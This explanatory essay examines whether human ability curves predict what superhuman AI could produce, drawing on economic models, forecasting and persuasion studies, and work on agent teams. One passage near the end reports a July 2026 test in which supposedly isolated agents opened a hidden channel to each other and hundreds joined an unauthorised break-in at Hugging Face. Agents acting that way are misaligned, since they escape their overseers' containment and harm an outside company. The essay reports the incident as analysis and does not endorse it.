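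Research taste may not be a general ability. One critic of the AI Futures Model describes taste as a collection of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and says people learn these rules by watching experiments succeed and fail. On this view, old rules stop applying as research moves into unfamiliar territory, and researchers have to build new ones from new experiments. An AI that read every textbook and interviewed every expert would therefore get a large one-time boost.

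If the critic is right, the human curve partly measures experience. The best researchers might have a taste of 3.7 partly because they have seen more experiments or learned more from each one, and an AI with the same learning ability would need its own experiments to keep up. How far taste could rise would then depend on how many experiments the project could run and how quickly the AI learned from them. Machines could still have a large advantage, because a small experiment could be enough for an efficient learner. The critic's view suggests that the horizontal axis should include experience as well as ability. The AI Futures Model includes experiments in the throughput half of research effort, but in its formula taste depends only on effective compute.

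### A forecast without superhuman taste

Kwa responded to his own doubts by building a model that leaves out taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he wrote in February 2026, describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He also left out time horizons. One parameter in the larger model controls whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, and changing it could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. As with taste, the data on time horizons cover a short stretch of the curve, and the forecast depends on the rest of it.

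In place of taste, the simpler model uses the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. People do only the remaining tasks, so they can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each. If AI does half the tasks, human labour goes twice as far, and if it does 99%, human labour goes 100 times as far. Software then improves according to this equation:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

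In the model, L is human labour, C is computing power, and α and ζ are exponents below 1 that represent diminishing returns. With an illustrative α of 0.2, automating 99% of tasks makes software progress only about 2.5 times as fast, because 100^0.2 is about 2.5. Growth in computing power has a larger effect than automation.

The share f also follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows. Its ceiling is known, because a share can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows whether taste has a limit of 5 or 5,000. How fast f climbs is still uncertain. METR assumes that moving from 50% to 73% takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The two changes that delay the forecast most are slower automation and a higher β, which means that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate.

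The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, without any AI researcher having better taste than the best person. Kwa made several conservative choices. For example, AI never does quite all of the work, and it can't make up for a task it can't do by doing more of the others. Most of the parameters are educated guesses based on other forecasts and on asking around, and he spent only about 15 hours on the project. Much of the result depends on his assumption that computing power will keep growing rapidly until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

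If the model is roughly right, the shape of the human taste curve has little effect on when AI takes over most AI research, but it matters more for what happens next. Kwa restricts his forecast to the period before AI surpasses the best researchers. He says later progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. At three gaps, the exponential's lead over the best researcher is just over one order of magnitude, and the straight line's is well short of one.

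## Tasks where more ability stops paying, and tasks that need more than human ability

Since human data can't show how the ability-output curve continues beyond the human range, a forecaster has to look at the task itself. Some tasks have a best possible result, and if the best people are already close to it, extending their curve will overestimate what a more able machine produces. Other tasks are beyond everyone, so human data show no output at any level of ability, and extending the curve would predict that a machine will also produce nothing.

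### How far ahead anyone can predict

Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins, then makes a weighted coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads among the 100, and a player guesses how the weighted coin will land. A player who ignores the 100 coins will be right half the time, while one who counts them will be right about 54% of the time. Nobody can do better, because the rest is chance. The ability-output curve for this game rises slightly at the level of ability needed to count to 100 and is flat from there on.

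Forecasters call the error that no amount of skill can remove irreducible uncertainty, and it is hard to see in their results. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If an event has probability p, the best possible average score is p × (1 − p). *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* puts the average for superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, at 0.081 as of October 2025. That score is about the best possible if every question had a 9% chance of going one way, but far from it if the answers were knowable in advance.

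The small measurement errors that spoil weather forecasts keep doubling, as they do in any chaotic system, and this gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast is useful:

forecast horizon = error-doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If errors double every day and a half and start at a thousandth of the largest tolerable error, forecasts stay usable for about ten doublings, or 15 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add ten doublings and extend that to 30 days. A further thousandfold improvement would extend it only to 45 days.

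This formula overestimates how much forecast time is gained by reducing the initial error in the real atmosphere, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. If the first halving of the error added a day and a half, and each later halving added only 90% as much time as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 15 days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also gives about 15 days as the point where weather forecasts become random.

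A more able forecaster can build a better model and get more out of each measurement, but can't recover measurements that nobody took. But some goals don't depend on long forecasts. A sailor can't predict where gusts will push her boat over the next hour, but she can reach the harbour by correcting her course every few seconds. Where someone can act as events unfold, more ability may keep improving results well past the forecast horizon.

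### Tasks with a best possible result

Any adult can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses. Draughts is much harder, but in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. In either game, even the most able machine can do no better than draw against a perfect player.

Much ordinary work is closer to noughts and crosses than to research, because people can already do it almost perfectly. If a bookkeeper enters 99.5% of invoices correctly, a perfect machine can improve on only the remaining 0.5%. The value of that gain depends on what a mistake costs. A firm that spends a few pounds fixing each wrong invoice will hardly notice, but a similar improvement in checking aircraft parts could be worth a great deal.

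### When something else is scarce

More ability can also stop helping because it depends on something else that is in short supply. In an article for a general audience, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu give the example of a baseball batter. Some balls will be out of reach and others will arrive too fast, however clever the batter's brain is.

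The same two researchers, a neuroscientist and an economist, built a model of the whole economy on this idea. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs bodies, machines or presence. If I is the output of the intelligence sector and P that of the physical sector, total output Y is:

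Y = (τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight τ sets the importance of the physical sector, and ρ controls how easily one kind of output can replace the other. With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean from the weak-link example. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, total output requires both sectors and can't exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P, however large I becomes.

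That ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. In this table, the two sectors have equal weight, both start at 1, and physical output stays fixed.

| Output of the intelligence sector | Total output, elasticity 0.6 | Total output, elasticity 0.9 | Total output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 16.5 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 512 | Unlimited |

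Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work at 0.6. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so they borrowed the figure from studies of how easily machines replace labour in American factories. At 0.6 the ceiling is low and close, while at 0.9 it is so high that it would hardly matter for a long time. Their model has a ceiling at any elasticity below 1, but it doesn't establish whether that ceiling is at 3 or at 500.

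The ceiling also rises with physical output. Capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. One reader of the general article objected that AI could make physical output grow much faster by designing robots and the factories to build them. Kording and Marinescu counter that physical things have improved slowly so far. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later, and the price is now falling more slowly. But people designed those robots, so the trend is only a rough guide to how fast prices would fall if far more able engineers did the work.

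Their evidence for decreasing returns to human intelligence is weaker. They cite the Swedish plateau in earnings, which the Norwegian and Finnish data contradict. They also cite Lewis Terman's long study of gifted children, which turned away two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low, but this shows that one test missed two very able scientists, not that extra ability is worth little. They add that American workers saved only about 1.4% of their time with generative AI in late 2024, but AI systems then were worse than skilled people at most jobs.

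In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed limits on what greater ability can achieve: the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow; the need for data; chaotic systems; people's laws and habits; and the laws of physics. He expected a very able AI to find ways around many of these over time, for example by designing experiments that need less waiting. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. He doubted a hundredfold speedup was possible because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

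### The claim that people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass people at chess but think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already close to the limit at both tasks.

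Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) made a similar argument about long-term strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. The further ahead someone plans, the more noise accumulates and the less an advantage in processing information helps. They concluded that an AI with long-term goals would have no great advantage over people who use AI for short-term tasks such as coding. As partial evidence, they noted that chief executives, whose job is largely long-term strategy, score only moderately above average on cognitive tests.

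Those moderate scores suggest that a chief executive needs many things besides ability, which supports Barak and Edelman's view that a more able planner won't automatically win. They don't show that returns to ability diminish, because boards that choose on many traits could pick people with moderate scores even if each SD of ability added the same amount. If company boards picked the best one in 1,000 candidates on the total of ten independent and equally important traits, one of which was cognitive ability, the people they picked would average about 3.4 SDs above the mean on the total but only about 1.1 on ability. A machine that was average on the other nine traits would need 10.7 SDs of ability to match the typical chief executive if the traits add together, and might never match one if a company needs all ten.

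In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2014) disputed the argument that a much more able machine could do only slightly better than people, since the computation needed for many problems grows enormously with their size. He replied that these limits usually apply to exact solutions of the hardest cases, while most useful work needs only a good approximation. He added that an AI could use more computing power, and that a slight advantage can bring a large reward in a competition.

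The coin game shows how a slight advantage could do this. Counting the coins improves a player's average Brier score by only 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2475. But if the player bets at even odds against someone who doesn't count, and stakes more when the count is more lopsided, they would typically have about 150 times their starting sum after 1,000 games. A forecaster who looked only at winnings would therefore think skill matters far more in this game than one who looked only at accuracy.

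The winnings from greater ability depend on having weaker opponents. Hindustan Times reports that one developer used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it probably owes something to luck. A co-founder of the developer's company predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate such markets. If they do, they will mostly be betting against each other, and a system as accurate as the developer's will win much less.

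### Persuasion in 2026

Researchers have now tested both of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

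The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

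| Persuaders | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of people. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, and the best reached 9.9 points.

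The AI scored around eight SDs above the typical debater, measured by the SD between persuaders within each human group. That SD was only about 0.7 points, and practice, prizes and eight hours of coaching had changed the debaters' average only a little, so someone who saw only the human results could easily have concluded that persuasion has a ceiling at about ten points.

People's persuasiveness hit a ceiling mostly because of how fast they can write. The coached debaters, who were the most persuasive people in the study, took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. At its own speed, the AI was much more persuasive than the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short replies at human speed, that advantage disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right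 that people are near the limit of how persuasive a short message can be.

More words bring diminishing returns too. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one made about 37, and the extra claims brought 4.2 more points of persuasion. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, in replies of around 900 words. Few people would read six replies that long in a chat, so the reader's attention would limit further gains.

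In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

At a follow-up a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

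These results contradict a general claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers. They provide little evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. Results could also differ in spoken conversation or between people who know each other.

### Forecasting in 2026

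On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants predicted, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

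The win is modest evidence that AI has passed the best human forecasters. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and luck can affect the result of a contest that lasts a few months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, calls such contests "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

Earlier in the year, Metaculus ran a stricter test, comparing the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means the two teams did equally well. It had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every individual AI system. In February,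 Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. In July, according to Hindustan Times, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters on another set of questions.

These results show parity, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted AI would reach but not meaningfully exceed. An AI on its way to surpassing people would also reach parity, so the results can't yet settle the question.

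In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will forecast far better than the best people. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues, takes the other side. Alexander replies that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep results uncertain. The markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus questions.

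Alexander then estimates how well AI might forecast, on a rough scale where the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He gets 56 if AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple models, and 65 if it improves by as much as Samotsvety, a team of outstanding forecasters, improved on ordinary superforecasters. Both figures assume that the next gain will be as large as an earlier one, which would be wrong if a limit is near.

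A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) suggests that most people are far from the limit. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. If world politics behaved like the weather formula, with errors doubling every 20 days, superforecasters would have needed starting information about 4,000 times as accurate to do this. More likely, they made better use of the same news. The comparison shows how much room there was above regular forecasters, but not how much remains above superforecasters.

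People may also perform badly for reasons that don't apply to machines. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) of jobs where experts perform well, such as weather forecasting, and jobs where they perform badly, such as stockbroking, intelligence analysis and deciding on parole. In many of the second group, experts rarely find out quickly whether they were right, so they learn little from experience. The curve for such a job may look flat even though better performance is possible. A developer can give an AI system quick feedback by providing only the information available on some past date, asking it to predict what happened next, and comparing its answer with the actual outcome. This can be repeated thousands of times.

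The newest systems are less proven on other kinds of question. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks people are still better at predicting events years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy change would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing AI systems on a strategy game similar to Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

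### Tasks that no person can do

If a thousand able people attempt a task and all fail, we can be fairly sure that people like them succeed less than 0.3% of the time, but we learn almost nothing about how often someone slightly more able would succeed. Any curve fitted to their results will be a flat line at zero, and extending it gives zero at every higher level of ability.

On long tasks, output could jump from almost nothing as ability rises. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one job in 23,000. At 99.9%, the worker will finish 37% of jobs, and at 99.99%, about 90%. A forecaster with data only from workers below 99% would see almost no finished jobs. If the data came only from workers above 99.9%, the forecaster would see output leveling off near its maximum. Real workers do finish long projects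 because they check their steps and repair mistakes, but checking also takes ability.

For some tasks, the threshold is finishing in time. To separate the effect of a policy from ten other yes-or-no conditions, a forecaster might need a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. At an hour each, that would take a person about half a working year, and the policy decision might be made before then. An AI system could do it with a modest amount of computing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also lists recent AI work on open mathematical problems.

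Genewein and colleagues also stress that a machine far more able than people would not be omnipotent. Building a perpetual motion machine is impossible, but in data on people it has the same success rate, zero, as a task that needs slightly more ability than anyone has.

Results on easier versions of a task are a better guide. In the 1,000-step example, a worker who gets each step right 98% of the time would finish a 100-step version about 13% of the time, and one who gets each step right 99% of the time would finish it about 37% of the time. A forecaster could use those results to work out how quickly mistakes fall as ability rises, and then how few mistakes the full job allows. This wouldn't show when a machine will be that accurate, and it would fail if the long job contained a kind of step that the short one didn't.

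## Copies, speed and coordination

The argument's fourth premise is that one individual's output is the right thing to forecast. An employer cannot copy its best worker, but a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow, and better hardware can make each copy faster. Human curves cover only the ability of each copy, but the company's total output also depends on the number of copies, their speed and how well they work together.

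### Trading quality for quantity

The simplest way to combine ability and number is this formula:

output = quality × N^λ

Quality is what one copy produces alone, N is the number of copies, and λ (lambda) describes how well the work divides among them. If λ is 1, ten copies produce ten times as much as one. λ is lower when copies repeat each other's work or wait for each other, and the resulting loss is called the parallelisation penalty. The AI Futures Model sets λ to 0.5 for coding labour, so 100 copies produce only ten times as much as one.

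The formula also gives the number of median workers needed to match one better worker, such as the AI Futures Model's best human researcher (3.7 times the median) or its superintelligent researcher (about 50 times the median).

| λ | Median copies that match a worker 3.7 times as good | Median copies that match a worker 50 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78 | 460,000 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 270 |
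| 0.9 | 4.3 | 77 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 50 |

λ affects whether a small lead in ability could be decisive. On the convex curve from the first section, a developer with a system at eleven SDs produces 24% more than a rival with one at ten. The rival could make up the difference by running 24% more copies at a λ of 1, 54% more at 0.5, or about twice as many at 0.3. So even if the human curve is convex and carries over to machines, a rival with more computers could cancel the lead, unless the work is very hard to divide among copies.

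Some jobs are easier to divide among copies than others. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers' questions at once, so λ is close to 1 for that job. Research is harder to divide, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that make the same discovery add hardly more to knowledge than one team would, whereas a second factory making the same robot doubles the number of robots. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

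Where work does divide well, AI has an advantage over human workers because it can be copied. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A company that trained a model on 30,000 chips could then use them to run 1,000 copies on 30 chips each. With twice as many chips, the company could run twice as many copies and also train a better model. If the better model made each copy 10% more productive and still ran on 30 chips, total output would be 2.2 times as high.

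But better models often need more computing power per copy. If a better model needs four times as much, a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a quarter as many copies. At a λ of 0.5, the better model is worth using if it's at least twice as good, while at a λ of 1 it has to be at least four times as good.

### Problems that more copies can't solve

The formula assumes that enough weaker workers can always match a stronger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls this implausible for AI research. Standard models of technological progress measure all researchers' effort in a single unit and add it up, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

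Whether many copies of a weaker system can replace a more able one depends on how likely each copy is to succeed. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem and the copies try independently, 100 copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 have a 95% chance. If each copy's chance is one in a million, it takes about 700,000 copies for a 50% chance, and if the chance is zero, no number is enough. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check but hard for a business plan.

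Attempts by copies of the same model aren't independent, because the copies share blind spots. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one half of a field and no chance of solving the rest. On a problem picked at random, 100 copies would succeed 43% of the time, and adding more copies could never raise that above 50%. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects AI teams to become more varied than human teams eventually, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain.

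Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Greater efficiency has the same effect as more copies. People have to do the remaining tasks, so there is a limit to total research output even with unlimited copies:

maximum output = output of the human staff alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

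In this formula, α is capability, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the maximum output is about six times what the staff could produce alone. Moving staff to the remaining tasks would only double output, but abundant AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work on these. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. Going from 50% to 90% therefore raises the maximum about sixtyfold, while adding copies doesn't raise it.

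Tadepalli used data on recent progress to estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computers and human researchers. In his model, this happens only if capability and efficiency each have a return above 1. That means doubling the total of all past research more than doubles both the output limit in the formula and the amount of automated work. He estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them.

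On these figures, a shortage of AI labour is more likely to hold research back than a shortage of tasks AI can do. But the capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which are a poor guide to how an AI system compares with people. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and a shortage of it could slow research even if both returns are high.

### Faster workers

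Running a copy faster avoids the parallelisation penalty, because a single worker doesn't duplicate its own work or need to hold meetings with itself. Fifty copies with a λ of 0.5 produce about seven times as much as one, while one copy running fifty times as fast produces fifty times as much if the work is all thinking. The formula becomes:

output = quality × speed × N^λ

But most work isn't all thinking. Suppose a research project has ten rounds, each with eight days of thinking and two days of waiting for an experiment to finish, for a total of 100 days. A researcher who thinks fifty times as fast would finish in 21.6 days, and even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 20 days of waiting.

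Extra copies could plan other experiments while one runs, but they couldn't make it finish sooner. Trammell points out that some of the computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More computers let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

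Greater ability can reduce the number of rounds a project needs, which saves waiting time that greater speed can't. If better choices cut the project from ten rounds to five, it takes 50 days at human speed and 10.8 days at fifty times human speed. Almost all of those 10.8 days are spent waiting, so running fewer experiments is the main way to finish sooner. A fast AI system may therefore gain more from good research taste than a person does.

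Some work also has to wait for experiments or people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. They also imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on his reply to the Soviet leader. If a person has to approve each step an AI takes, the time that person needs similarly limits output.

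### The best size for a team

A fixed λ doesn't explain why some groups work together better than others. In their model of firms, Imas and colleagues give each worker a coordination score as well as competence. Their worked example uses this formula:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the team's competence, m is the number of workers, y is their average coordination score, and φ (phi) is the benefit of dividing the work, which they set at 1.75. The middle part of the formula rises quickly while the first few workers specialise, then levels off. If y is below 1, the last part falls as the team grows, because each person has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker peaks when the loss from adding one more person equals the gain, at this size:

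best size = φ/(1 − y) − 1

| Coordination score (y) | Best team size | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | No limit | No limit |

One of the coders from the earlier example, with a coordination score of 0.75, produces 3.6 units alone. Six such coders in one firm produce 5.0 each, and twelve produce 4.8 each, so twelve coders produce more as two firms of six.

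In the formula, the best team size doesn't depend on competence. If AI systems became better than every person at every task but coordinated only as well as the average person in the example, the best AI team would still have about seven copies, though it would produce much more.

The example also shows why tests of individuals can miss what a worker contributes. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators, who have skills of only 1 in both coding and writing but a coordination score of 0.97. Each would produce about 2.3 units alone, less than anyone else, and so would rank last on a curve fitted to people working alone. But adding one to each of two teams of coders and writers raises total output from 165 to 182, or about 8 units per coordinator.

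AI systems could eventually score above 1. People have limited attention, lose detail when they explain their work to someone else, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, can pass on all their working notes, and can pursue the same goal. But the gains from adding copies grow slowly when the score is just above 1. At 1.05, a large team would have to grow a thousandfold to raise output per copy by 41%. Imas and colleagues describe their formula as somewhat ad hoc, so the best team sizes it gives illustrate how much coordination matters and aren't forecasts.

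### How well AI agents work together now

Current AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) appear to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in which output grew as N^λ with λ between 0.48 and 0.68. At those values, matching a worker 3.7 times as good takes between 7 and 15 copies, and matching one 50 times as good takes between about 315 and 3,500. But Ord's figures ignore the time teams save. If four agents use as much computing as one agent working twice as long, a company in a hurry may still prefer the four.

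Imas and colleagues also cite a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks. Coordination probably didn't cause all of these failures, because a single agent would also have failed at some of the tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks down the study's failures in more than 200 runs. About 42% came from problems such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of results. Some of these problems, such as ambiguous instructions, would also affect a single agent. Still, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't fix all the failures, because even very able workers can fail in a badly designed organisation.

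In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams more directly. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the tools, instructions and computing power the same. In some teams the agents worked separately, and in others they reported to a central agent or talked among themselves. More able models did better on average under every structure, and teams did worse when their structure didn't suit the task. Imas and colleagues report that on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, adding agents cut performance by 39–70%. In teams without coordination, errors grew by up to 17.2 times.

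Computing power matters when comparing teams of agents with single agents. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on two reasoning benchmarks, in which a single agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team that used the same amount of computing power. Very long tasks are the likely exception, because a single agent gets worse at picking out what matters as its record of the work grows.

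However, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of Claude agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. Both results could be right, since teams usually use more computing power than a lone agent, and a research question that needs many separate searches is easier to divide than a chain of reasoning. Epoch AI expects developers to train future models to work together instead of assigning each agent a fixed role. If that works, today's λ will be too low for later systems.

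Training models to work in groups has been difficult so far. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in September 2026 that models trained this way easily end up working separately. He attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents may more often be able to coordinate than willing to do so on their assigned task. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of organisation because the agents weren't doing their job. But hundreds of agents also shared information and acted on it, even though nobody had set up a way for them to do so.

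### Rare talent and pay

Copying also changes what we can infer from pay data. Some of the evidence for a steep human curve is that top earners have unusually high ability. But very able people's pay depends partly on how rare they are, because customers and employers compete for their limited time.

Suppose an excellent tax adviser saves each client £10,000 a year and an ordinary one saves each client £6,000. The excellent adviser has time for only 100 clients, who will each pay up to £4,000 extra, or up to £400,000 a year in total. Then suppose several companies sell AI systems as good as this adviser, and 100,000 people use them instead of ordinary advisers. Their combined savings rise by £400 million a year, but competition pushes the fee down towards the system's running cost, so the £4,000 premium disappears. The adviser's pay is therefore a poor guide both to what each copy earns and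 to what all the copies produce.

Imas and colleagues get a similar result in their model. With only people in the economy, each coder or writer earns 4.15 and each coordinator 2.41. When companies can rent copies of an AI system about as good as the average person at working alone and at coordinating, prices fall. Coders and writers then earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30, although all keep their jobs and none has become less able. If the AI instead becomes better than any person at both tasks, coders and writers earn 0.39.

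If only one company has the better AI tax adviser, it can charge close to the full £4,000 and serve more than 100 clients. A lead in ability could then be worth far more to the company than the same lead is to a human adviser. But that revenue would shrink quickly once another company reached the same level.

### How much labour copying could supply

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power, and most of them increase the number, speed or coordination of workers rather than their ability. A digital system can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold far more in working memory. It can move between computers, so it doesn't depend on any one machine. Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can also share what they learn directly, so if one spends months becoming a specialist, thousands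 can start with its training.

They also describe disadvantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, because they don't rely on digital computation. The AI researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people have to build compact mental models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that machines may never need to learn to do this.

The number of AI copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling by at least a factor of four a year, counting only better hardware and software. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that the savings could be smaller, because newer models may need much more computing power and companies may use much of their computing power for AI research rather than running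 copies.

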